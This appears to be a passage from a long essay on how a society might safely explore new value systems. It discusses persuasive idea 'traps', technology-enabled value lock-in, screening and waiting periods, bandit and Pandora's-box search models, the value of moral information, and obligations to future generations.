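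Someone who does convert faces a disagreement with their former self. Blanchard and Paul point out that if the convert has learned no new facts and only sees the old ones differently, neither self is clearly in a better position to judge. They discuss Daniel Garber's view of Pascal's argument that people should live as if God exists. Garber thinks religious practice may produce belief even if God does not exist, and that the believer could not then tell that anything had gone wrong. He advises such a believer to keep believing but also keep reviewing the evidence, and to be very cautious about acting on the new belief when the stakes are high. A society that had just changed its values could likewise postpone anything irreversible.

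### Changes that nobody would have chosen all at once

A society can also end up with values it would once have rejected, even if no single experience or argument converted it. This is part of Roger Dearnaley's worry about values that drift at random, since most people might approve of each change as it came.

Suppose each generation accepts any value system that differs from its own on at most ten of the 200 questions in the earlier count. Every generation could then approve of the next one's values, yet after twenty changes people could disagree with the first generation about all 200.

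Dearnaley compares this to removing grains from a heap of sand, because nobody can say exactly which change went too far. Love can change people just as gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a relationship that begins with a smile and a cup of coffee. None of the early steps is transformative, but after several decades the couple may have preferences and plans neither could have imagined at the start.

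An AI that did what people wanted would not necessarily prevent this. At each stage it would serve the people then alive, who would have no obvious reason to defer to the generation that first built it. Dearnaley is unsure whether they should, and asks whether the first generation has any right to judge its distant descendants. A society that could never go beyond what its founders would accept might still have slavery.

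He would like values to change only for good reasons, ones that earlier people would accept after enough reflection. This would allow the abolition of slavery even if many people in 1700 would have rejected it at first. But people who reflected in different ways might accept different changes, as with Carlsmith's ideal selves. A simpler precaution is to compare each proposed change with the values of several past generations as well as the present one. A large difference would give people a reason to look again before making the change permanent, though it wouldn't prove that anything had gone wrong.

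### How a mistake could become permanent

People today have several ways to escape bad values. Forethought argues that advanced AI could lead to technologies that remove many of these ways, perhaps within a few decades.

Death regularly takes power away from people who will not change their minds. Forethought imagines Stalin being able to make digital copies of himself in the 1950s. He could then have filled the government, the police and the army with copies that never aged.

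Young people also tend to bring new values. Forethought cites Max Planck's suggestion that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. Moral progress may work similarly. If people could choose the values of the AI systems they built, and perhaps of their own children, they could unintentionally end this process. A dictator who could design a whole population would not need to spy on people, because they would sincerely approve of the regime.

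People might also make their own values permanent. A religious believer could choose to become incapable of doubt, for example, and a party loyalist could make their loyalty irrevocable. Others might do the same under social pressure, to prove how firmly they rejected a hated view.

Weaker ideas would become dangerous if people could make themselves unable to doubt them. Someone who did this while an idea still appealed to them could believe it forever, even if its appeal would normally have faded within a month.

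Institutions could become permanent as well. A dominant government could train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, and put it in charge of robot soldiers and police. It could store copies in several places in case some were damaged, and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goal. Forethought compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the United States Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

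Past regimes often fell because of new inventions, natural disasters or foreign rivals. Forethought thinks these shocks could become rare once a society had made nearly every possible discovery and could predict most disasters. A world government would have no foreign rivals. Rivals would also matter less if defence became much easier than attack, because the groups that first settled other star systems could then keep them indefinitely.

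A government would not need all of this technology from the start. Forethought gives the example of leaders who can secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure it for another twenty, and then for another forty. If this continued for thirteen stages, with each stage twice as long as the last, the leaders would hold power for nearly 82,000 years. If each stage had a 95% chance of success, their chance of completing all thirteen would be 0.95^13, or about 51%.

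This calculation assumes that each success lets leaders secure twice as much time as before, which no government has done. Societies have kept changing so far, but Forethought replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. The comparison shows only that long periods of change can end. Forethought, which doesn't claim that lock-in is certain, expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

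Fear of traps could lead to lock-in. Forethought mentions highly persuasive new ideologies among the dangers that might lead governments to adopt widespread surveillance. It also notes that people may think it reckless not to lock in their values if a fascist regime might take over later. But a society that locked in its values to avoid a trap would keep any serious mistakes it had already made.

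### Screening ideas before people meet them

One safeguard in the memo would use AI to examine ideas before people heard them. Researchers already study the inner workings of AI systems to learn whether they did well on a task for the usual reasons or by some trick. The author suggests doing something similar with simulated human brains. The AI would pass an idea if it led a simulated person to accept a new value through an argument that seemed sound to them, and flag it if it exploited some weakness in their brain.

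One reader doubted that anyone could list in advance all the legitimate ways to justify a value. Exploring might reveal good kinds of reasoning that the list left out. Experiences are even harder to classify. Someone who gives up cruelty after living among its victims may not have followed an argument, but few people would call the change a malfunction.

Screening helps only if it removes a larger share of the traps than of the good value systems. In the earlier example, a screen that removed half of each would leave the peak at about 39% and double the number of trials needed to reach it. A screen that blocked everything unusually persuasive might remove as large a share of the good value systems as of the traps, or a larger one.

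The memo also mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a claim without revealing anything else. Alice might tell Bob that she has found a value system with a property they both think a good one must have, and Bob might worry that she only wants to convert him. A zero-knowledge proof could convince him that the value system has the property without exposing him to its details. But they would have to define the property precisely enough to prove it, which is easier for logical consistency than for kindness, and a value system that is a trap might also have the property.

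Another reader proposed a duty to listen that covers only value systems that endorse a duty to keep listening. This rule would exclude the most obvious traps, whose followers believe they must never consider anything else. People could apply it without studying a value system closely, by watching whether its followers talked to outsiders and sometimes left. But the reader suspected that subtler traps would get through. A value system might permit its followers to keep listening but leave them with no interest in doing so.

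If none of these safeguards worked reliably, humanity could try many designs for reflection in separate parts of the universe. The author suggests that moral trade might then let the few successes make up for many failures.

### Trials that people can undo

One reader of the memo argued that a trap is distinguished by people's inability to get out of it, and that this might be easier to test than whether someone had adopted a value for good reasons. MacAskill similarly lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way for humanity to keep its options open. For example, a community might adopt a value system for ten years, after which its old laws would return unless it voted to keep the new ones.

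The people voting would be the ones who had changed, so if the trial had converted them, the result of the vote would already be settled. Parfit described a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants, but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can cancel, and he makes her promise not to cancel it even if he later asks her to. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts that if he loses his ideals, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist.

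Explorers could make a similar arrangement by leaving the decision to people who had not taken part. But Parfit's Russian might change his mind for a good reason, such as learning that the gift would harm the peasants. His wife would then have to break her promise or let the gift go ahead even though he now knew it was wrong. Undoing a change in someone's values against their present wishes would be much more serious, particularly if the new values were better.

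A person who agreed to such a reversal beforehand could give unusually useful testimony about a new way of life. If technology could restore their old values without erasing their memories, they could judge that life by their old standards while remembering what it was like. Their recommendation would be more informative than that of Paul's vampires, though it would still favour the old standards. Nobody yet knows how to restore a person's values in this way.

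A waiting period would be much easier to arrange. If people had to wait several years before permanently altering their own minds or laws, an idea with only brief appeal would usually lose it before they could act. The wait would not stop a value system whose appeal lasted longer.

### Whether such traps exist

A sceptic can reply that nobody has found a value system that meets the memo's definition of a trap. Billions of people have considered Christianity or Islam without converting, and many converts have later left. Blanchard and Paul cite research suggesting that religious conversions are usually gradual, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that merely considering a religion is enough to convert someone.

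Groups with a reputation for brainwashing have also failed to recruit and keep most of the people they reached. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker studied about a thousand people who attended the Unification Church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join, and most of those who did had left within two years. These people were already interested enough to attend, so presumably a much smaller proportion of the general public would have joined.

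The memo's case therefore rests mainly on future technology. Its author argues that humanity has explored only a tiny part of the space of ideas and is unlikely to have come near the limit of how viral ideas can be. This is a good reason to expect more persuasive ideas, but it doesn't show that any idea could permanently convert most of the people who considered it. Human minds may vary too much for that, or people may get bored. Researchers can't easily settle the question by experiment, since a successful test would permanently harm its participants.

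Weaker traps would make exploring much safer. If each trap in the earlier example caught only 5% of the people who considered it, the chance of meeting a good value system without getting caught would peak at about 89%, after about 370 trials. The author points out that less viral ideas could still do a lot of harm, especially if they spread through a whole society. But people who had not adopted them could argue against them, and those who had could still change their minds.

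Mistaking an idea for a trap also does harm. In July 1835 a mob in Charleston, South Carolina, seized abolitionist pamphlets from the post office and burned them, and the postmaster general let southern postmasters hold back such mail. Slaveholders considered the pamphlets dangerous, and they did threaten slavery. If people there had adopted a rule against dangerous ideas, slaveholders would have decided which ideas it covered.

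## How to choose directions on a limited budget

Even without the risk of traps, explorers would have to decide how many value systems to examine, which to examine first and when to stop. Statisticians and economists have studied the same problem for drug companies with more molecules than they can test and for job seekers who can't visit every employer. Their answers are exact only when each option has a definite score. Value systems don't have scores, so these calculations are only illustrations, but they show what the answer depends on.

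### How many value systems to try

Suppose a society lasts for 10,000 periods and lives by one value system in each. The supply of value systems is unlimited. Each system's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and living by a system for one period reveals its quality exactly. The society plans to try m value systems for one period each and then keep the best.

During the trials it gets an average quality of 1/2, so compared with a perfect value system it loses m/2 in total. The m qualities divide the range from 0 to 1 into m + 1 gaps, which are equal on average, so the best value system falls short of perfection by 1/(m + 1) on average. The society then loses that much in each of the remaining periods. If n is the total number of periods, its expected loss is:

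m/2 + (n − m)/(m + 1)

Each extra trial adds 1/2 to the first term and subtracts about (n + 1)/(m + 1)² from the second. The loss is smallest when these amounts are equal, which happens when m + 1 = √(2(n + 1)). For 10,000 periods, m is about 140.

| Value systems tried | Loss during the trials | Loss afterwards | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 908 | 913 |
| 50 | 25 | 195 | 220 |
| 100 | 50 | 98 | 148 |
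| 140 | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| 200 | 100 | 49 | 149 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 9 | 509 |

The loss is only about 6% greater with 100 or 200 trials than with 140, so the exact number of trials hardly matters. A society that could stop early would do better. If it kept the first value system it found with quality above 0.99, it would need about 100 trials on average and lose about 100 in total.

The number of possible value systems does not appear in the formula, so 140 trials would be right whether there were 2^200 of them or infinitely many. But a society with 100 periods should try about 13 value systems, and one with a million periods should try about 1,400. A society that expects to last longer should therefore try more value systems, but spend a smaller share of its time exploring.

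### Gambling on endless slot machines

Real trials rarely reveal quality exactly. *Bandit Problems With Infinitely Many Arms* (Berry, Chen and colleagues, 1997) covers this harder problem, using the slot machines that gamblers call one-armed bandits. A gambler faces an endless row of machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out, and learns from each play only whether it succeeded. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest share of failures that any strategy can achieve over n plays is between √(2/n) and 2/√n for large n. For 10,000 plays, that is between 1.4% and 2%. Berry and colleagues derived the lower figure by imagining a gambler who tries each of several machines once and then learns which is best, a case that gives the same formula as before.

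Bonald and Proutière, in *Two-Target Algorithms for Infinite-Armed Bandits with Bernoulli Rewards*, found a mistake in this proof. The proof assumed that the number of machines a gambler tries is unrelated to how good they are, but a gambler who has stayed with one machine for a long time has probably found a good one. Bonald and Proutière proved the lower figure differently and described a strategy that can get as close to that figure as one likes. The gambler drops any machine that fails early, tests the survivors for longer and keeps the first to pass. The gambler tries only about 71 machines on average, partly because they can stop early and partly because rejecting a machine takes at least one whole failure, whereas a trial in the earlier example loses only half a unit on average.

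Dropping a machine whenever it fails is a much worse strategy, because even excellent machines sometimes fail. Berry and colleagues showed that a gambler who does this over n plays fails about 1/ln(n) of the time, or 11% for 10,000 plays. A gambler who instead settles on the first machine to succeed 100 times in a row fails only about 2% of the time. A society that gave up a value system after its first bad decade would make the same mistake as the first gambler, since a drought might have caused the bad decade.

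But longer trials leave time for fewer trials. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (2015) describes this tradeoff as the main difficulty of having endless options, because explorers need to sample many options to include a good one and also need to learn enough about each.

### How common good value systems are

Bonald and Proutière also considered a case where only one machine in 10,000, rather than one in 100, comes within a percentage point of perfection. The lowest possible share of failures over 10,000 plays then rises from about 1.4% to about 6.7%, even though the gambler should try about three times as many machines.

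If only one value system in a million is good, a society would need to try about three million to have a 95% chance of finding one. A society that tried one in each of its 10,000 periods would have about a 1% chance of success, so it would need a faster way to explore than living by each value system in turn.

These calculations assume that quality has an upper limit. *Exploration Unbound* (2024) points out that earlier research on infinitely many options assumed this too. Suppose instead that the best of m value systems is typically worth √m, so that trying four times as many doubles the value of the best. The society should then maximize (n − m) × √m, which means exploring for a third of its time and trying about 3,300 value systems instead of 140. People who think the best value systems are enormously better than the good ones therefore have reason to explore much longer than people who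 think most good ones are about equally good.

Nobody knows which of these assumptions is closest to the truth about values. *Adaptive Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits* (2025) develops methods for explorers who don't know how common good options are. The methods need a usable score from each trial, and they aren't designed to find the best option, which is impossible when there are infinitely many.

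### Which to examine first

Explorers may have some idea in advance which value systems are promising. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) worked out the best order for a searcher, Pandora, to open several closed boxes. She knows what each box costs to open and how likely it is to contain each prize. She can open as many as she likes but keeps only the best prize she finds.

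Suppose one box has a 10% chance of holding a prize worth 200, and another has a 50% chance of holding a prize worth 60. Each box is otherwise empty and costs 5 to open. Pandora should open the long shot first, even though it is worth 20 on average and the safer box is worth 30.

Weitzman's rule gives each box a reservation price, which is the value of the prize Pandora would already have to hold for opening the box to be only just worth the cost. If she holds a prize worth z, opening the long shot has a one in ten chance of gaining her 200 − z. This is just worth the cost when 0.1 × (200 − z) = 5, so the reservation price is 150. For the safer box, 0.5 × (60 − z) = 5, so the reservation price is 50. Pandora should open the boxes in order of reservation price, highest first, and stop once her best prize beats the reservation price of every unopened box.

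She will want to open the long shot whatever she finds in the safer box, but if she opens the long shot first and finds the 200, she can stop and save the cost of the safer box. Starting with the long shot therefore saves her 5 one time in ten, raising her expected gain from 37 to 37.5. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives a similar explanation of an example with the same surprising result, in which the searcher learns more about what to do next by opening the less obvious box first.

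Weitzman concluded that options with a small chance of a large reward should be "prime candidates for early investigation". For values, this would mean examining strange but possibly excellent value systems before modest improvements on the present one, the opposite of what advocates of local search recommend.

The advice depends on having a large enough budget. If Pandora can open only one box, she should choose the safer one, which gains her an average of 25 after the cost of opening it, compared with 15 for the long shot. Weitzman acknowledged that his rule does not give the right order when the number of boxes she can open is limited. A society with time for only one or two experiments therefore has less reason to start with a long shot than a society with time for hundreds.

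Doval (2017) showed in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* that the order can also change if Pandora may take a box without looking inside. In the example, if the long shot turned out empty, she should take the safer box unopened. It can't be worse than nothing, so looking would cost 5 without changing her choice. Societies often adopt value systems without examining them, but unlike the box, a value system can be much worse than nothing.

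The rule doesn't help explorers who cannot tell in advance which value systems are more promising. Every box then has the same reservation price, and *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) notes that any search order is as good as any other.

### Whether to look at all

Exploring takes time that people could spend acting on the values they already have. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) propose a way to calculate what moral information is worth. They define moral information as any argument, intuition or experience that ought to change how confident someone is in a basic moral claim.

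Suppose a government thinks two moral views are equally likely to be right and has to choose between a risky act and a safe one. The risky act is worth 100 on one view and 0 on the other, an average of 50. The safe act is worth 60 on both views, so without more information the government should choose it. If the government could learn which view was right, it would have an even chance of getting 100 from the risky act or 60 from the safe one. That averages 80, which is 20 more than the 60 it would get without the information, so knowing the right view is worth 20.

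The government should pay up to 20 for this knowledge, though the knowledge may cost much less. If the safe act were worth 100 on both views, the knowledge would be worth nothing, because the government would choose the safe act anyway. The House of Commons heard evidence about the slave trade for about two years, then voted in 1791, by 163 to 88, to let it continue. The evidence had no immediate value, although it later helped the abolitionists win the argument.

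Moral inquiry rarely produces certainty. If the government's adviser identified the right view 80% of the time, the risky act would be worth 80 when the adviser recommended it, and the advice would be worth 10. If the adviser were right only 60% of the time, the advice would be worthless, because even when recommended, the risky act would be worth 60, which is no better than the safe act.

MacAskill and colleagues apply the method to a foundation with $10 million. It could buy mosquito nets, which would provide 100,000 extra years of healthy human life, or fund campaigns to get hens out of cages. The head of the foundation is 99% sure that freeing hens from cages has no value. She thinks there is a 1% chance that freeing one hen is worth a hundredth of a year of healthy human life, which would make the campaigns worth 3.8 million years. The nets have the higher expected value. But if she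 could learn the truth about hens before spending the money, there is a 1% chance that she would switch to the campaigns and gain another 3.7 million years. That chance is worth 37,000 years, which would cost $3.7 million to buy with nets, so she should pay up to that much to find out.

The result depends heavily on how reliable moral inquiry is. If the weight of philosophical argument favours the right answer 90% of the time, investigating the question is worth about $2.3 million. At 75% it is worth only about $300,000, and at 70% it is worth nothing, because she would stick with the nets whatever the answer was.

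MacAskill and colleagues suggest estimating the reliability of moral inquiry from how often past study has changed people's moral views for good reasons. The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected that frequent changes of mind might show overconfidence instead. MacAskill and colleagues reply that overconfidence, like self-interest and conformity, also stops people from changing their minds when they should. Both points are plausible, and together they leave the reliability of moral inquiry very uncertain. Professional philosophers' disagreement about moral theory adds to this uncertainty, though they may do better on practical questions such as the treatment of hens.

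MacAskill and colleagues estimate that the world probably spends less than 0.05% of its income on working out what people ought to do. Since every past generation did terrible things because of false moral views, they conclude that more such research is among the most important moral priorities. Their argument is strong if some of this research is reliable enough to change large decisions. It gives much less support to research whose conclusions nobody would act on.

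### When the scores are in doubt

All of these calculations need a single scale of value, which is part of what people are trying to find. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of Harry, who is choosing between chicken and a vegetarian meal. Under ordinary morality, the chicken scores 99 and the vegetarian meal 10, mainly because Harry would enjoy the chicken more. Under a rival view, animals matter as much as people.

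We can score the meals under the rival view by keeping Harry's enjoyment at its ordinary value and greatly increasing the importance of the animals. The chicken then scores −9,900 and the vegetarian meal 10. Or we can keep the animals at their ordinary value and make Harry's enjoyment far less important, so that the chicken scores −0.99 and the vegetarian meal 0.001. The importance of the animals relative to Harry's enjoyment is the same in both cases.

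Suppose Harry thinks there is a 1% chance that the rival view is right. Knowing whether it is right would be worth about 88 to him on the larger scale and about 0.01 on the smaller one, so he can't tell whether to spend ten years on the question or ten seconds. MacAskill and colleagues think people can often find reasonable ways to compare moral views, but admit that the choice is controversial.

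A society that tried 140 value systems would change in the process, and might give the highest score to whichever one it tried last.

### When options resemble one another

Value systems come in families, unlike Pandora's boxes, which are independent of one another. Suppose the 140 value systems a society tries belong to only ten families, and all members of a family are equally good. The society has then in effect made only ten trials. The best of ten falls short of perfection by 1/11 on average, so the society loses about 900 over the remaining periods, instead of the 70 it would have lost by trying one value system from each of 140 families.

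Similarities between directions can also guide the choice, because examining one direction reveals something about others like it. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, Pandora should first open a box whose contents are closely related to those of many others, but he doubted that anyone could find a simple rule for doing this. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, later showed that reservation prices still give the best order for many ways of learning during a search. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) describes a method that updates the probabilities after each box is opened and then recalculates the reservation prices.

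Both approaches require the searcher to know how the options are related. Slaveholding Athens and slaveholding Virginia had very different religions and governments, and it isn't obvious whether living under one would have revealed much about the other. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) also notes that Weitzman assumed a known distribution of rewards, but no one knows how likely an untried value system is to be good.

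### When a trial cannot be undone

Pandora can ignore a disappointing box, so a box's reservation price doesn't depend on how bad its worst contents are. This is why the rule favours long shots. But a society that tries a value system may be unable to go back.

Weitzman noted that his formula can include the chance that opening a box causes a catastrophe that ends the search and destroys every reward. If the long shot had a 10% chance of causing one, its reservation price would fall from 150 to about 68. If the chance were above about 15%, Pandora should open the safer box first. The formula treats a catastrophe as leaving her with nothing, but permanently adopting a bad value system could be much worse than that.

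Weitzman's rule also covers a miner whose only machine may break down after each mine. The miner should start with the mine that has the most gold for each percentage point of risk. Suppose one mine holds 100 units of gold and has a 10% chance of breaking the machine, and another holds 30 units and has a 2% chance. The miner gets 128 units on average by starting with the smaller mine, and 127 by starting with the larger one. Similarly, explorers might do well to leave dangerous experiments until last, even if those experiments would teach them the most.

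### Practical criteria

Explorers who can't calculate reservation prices can ask simpler questions about a proposed trial, such as whether people could undo it. Suppose a permanent change in a society's values is equally likely to be worth 100 or −60. Its expected value is 20, so making it now is better than never making it. But suppose the society could wait to find out which it was, and would lose 5 from the delay either way. It would then make the change only if it was good, so the expected value of waiting would be 45. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used this kind of reasoning to argue for caution about developing wild land.

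The case for waiting fails if people would learn nothing in the meantime. It gives little guidance when waiting also has permanent effects, as in the choice of whether to let people create digital minds.

Explorers can also consider how much a trial would add to the variety of value systems people have already examined. Seeking variety helps them avoid testing the same idea repeatedly under different names. But variety is a poor guide by itself, because a value system can be unusual only because it is terrible, and unfamiliar systems are harder to judge. It is most useful for choosing among proposals that all seem safe enough to try.

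Some opportunities to learn also disappear. Between 1936 and 1938, the Federal Writers' Project, a US government programme, collected more than 2,300 accounts from people who had been enslaved. Most were over eighty, and within twenty years hardly anyone could have given such an account. Many of the interviewers were white Southerners, which probably made people guarded, and nobody could repeat the interviews later under better conditions. Research can also be urgent because people are about to make a decision that depends on it. For example, research into whether digital minds can suffer will be much less useful after people have created billions of them.

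Urgency is easy to exaggerate. People who want to make a permanent change often claim that the chance will soon be gone. That claim is a good reason to collect evidence quickly, but a weaker reason to commit to a value system before that evidence is available.

Explorers can also favour questions that bear on many decisions. Learning which beings can suffer would affect farming, medical research, conservation and the treatment of digital minds, while learning whether the dead have a right to their good name would affect much less. In the government example, advice from an adviser who is right 95% of the time is worth 17.5 for one decision. Advice from one who is right 65% of the time is worth only 2.5 per decision, but 25 in total if it applies to ten similar decisions. If that adviser were right only 60% of the time, the advice would be worthless however many decisions it affected. Answers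 to the most general questions in ethics, such as whether moral realism is true, would affect almost everything, but they may be too unreliable to be useful because people have made little progress on these questions.

When the criteria conflict, reversibility usually deserves the most weight, because people who choose the wrong question or exaggerate its urgency can correct the mistake if their options are still open. The main exception is an option that will disappear no matter what anyone does, such as the chance to hear from the last people who lived by a value system. Recording their accounts takes few resources and doesn't commit anyone to living as they did.

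### Choosing for later generations

In the example of 10,000 periods, suppose each period is a generation. The 140 generations that explore each lose half a unit on average, while each later generation loses about 0.007. If every generation cared only about itself, generations would stop exploring once one of them found a value system better than the average of 1/2, which takes two trials on average. Later generations would then have a value system with a typical quality of 0.75, and the total loss would be about 2,500 instead of 140.

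Later generations therefore have a lot to gain if earlier ones explore more than they want to. But someone would have to make the earlier generations do it, and it is unclear who has that right. Experts might know best how long to explore, but the philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the authority to rule. Relying on volunteers would avoid part of the problem, because most people could go on living as before while 140 small communities of volunteers each tried a different value system at the same time.

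Permanent choices are harder to justify, because the people they affect most cannot vote or object. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from tables of life expectancy that a generation lasts about nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. Madison replied that the living also inherit improvements from the dead and owe something in return. He also argued that people can consent to old laws by not repealing them, but this is convincing only if they are able to repeal them.

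The US Constitution, drafted two years before Jefferson's letter, prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barred any amendment to that rule until then. In March 1861 Congress went further and approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment from letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. The Civil War began the next month, and too few states ratified the amendment for it to take effect. Its supporters had a serious reason, since they hoped to prevent a war, but they would have made the choice for every later generation, including the descendants of the people they were leaving in slavery.

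A generation has a better claim to make choices that its successors can reverse than permanent ones. It may also be justified in preventing others from making permanent choices, since this leaves more for later people to decide. But the people it restrains may lose something they value.

Some governments have appointed people to speak for later generations. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can advise public bodies but can't block their decisions. There is some evidence that such representatives change what people choose. Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues (2017) had groups of three decide whether to take more money for themselves or leave more for the next group. When one member was assigned to represent the next group, 60% of groups chose to leave more, compared with 28% of groups without a representative.

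Everyone in that experiment knew that the next group would want more money, but anyone who speaks for people living 300 years from now has to guess what they will value. If the drafters of the US Constitution had asked a South Carolina planter to represent the people of 2087, he might have argued for low public debt and good harbours without suspecting that those people would object to the clause protecting the slave trade.
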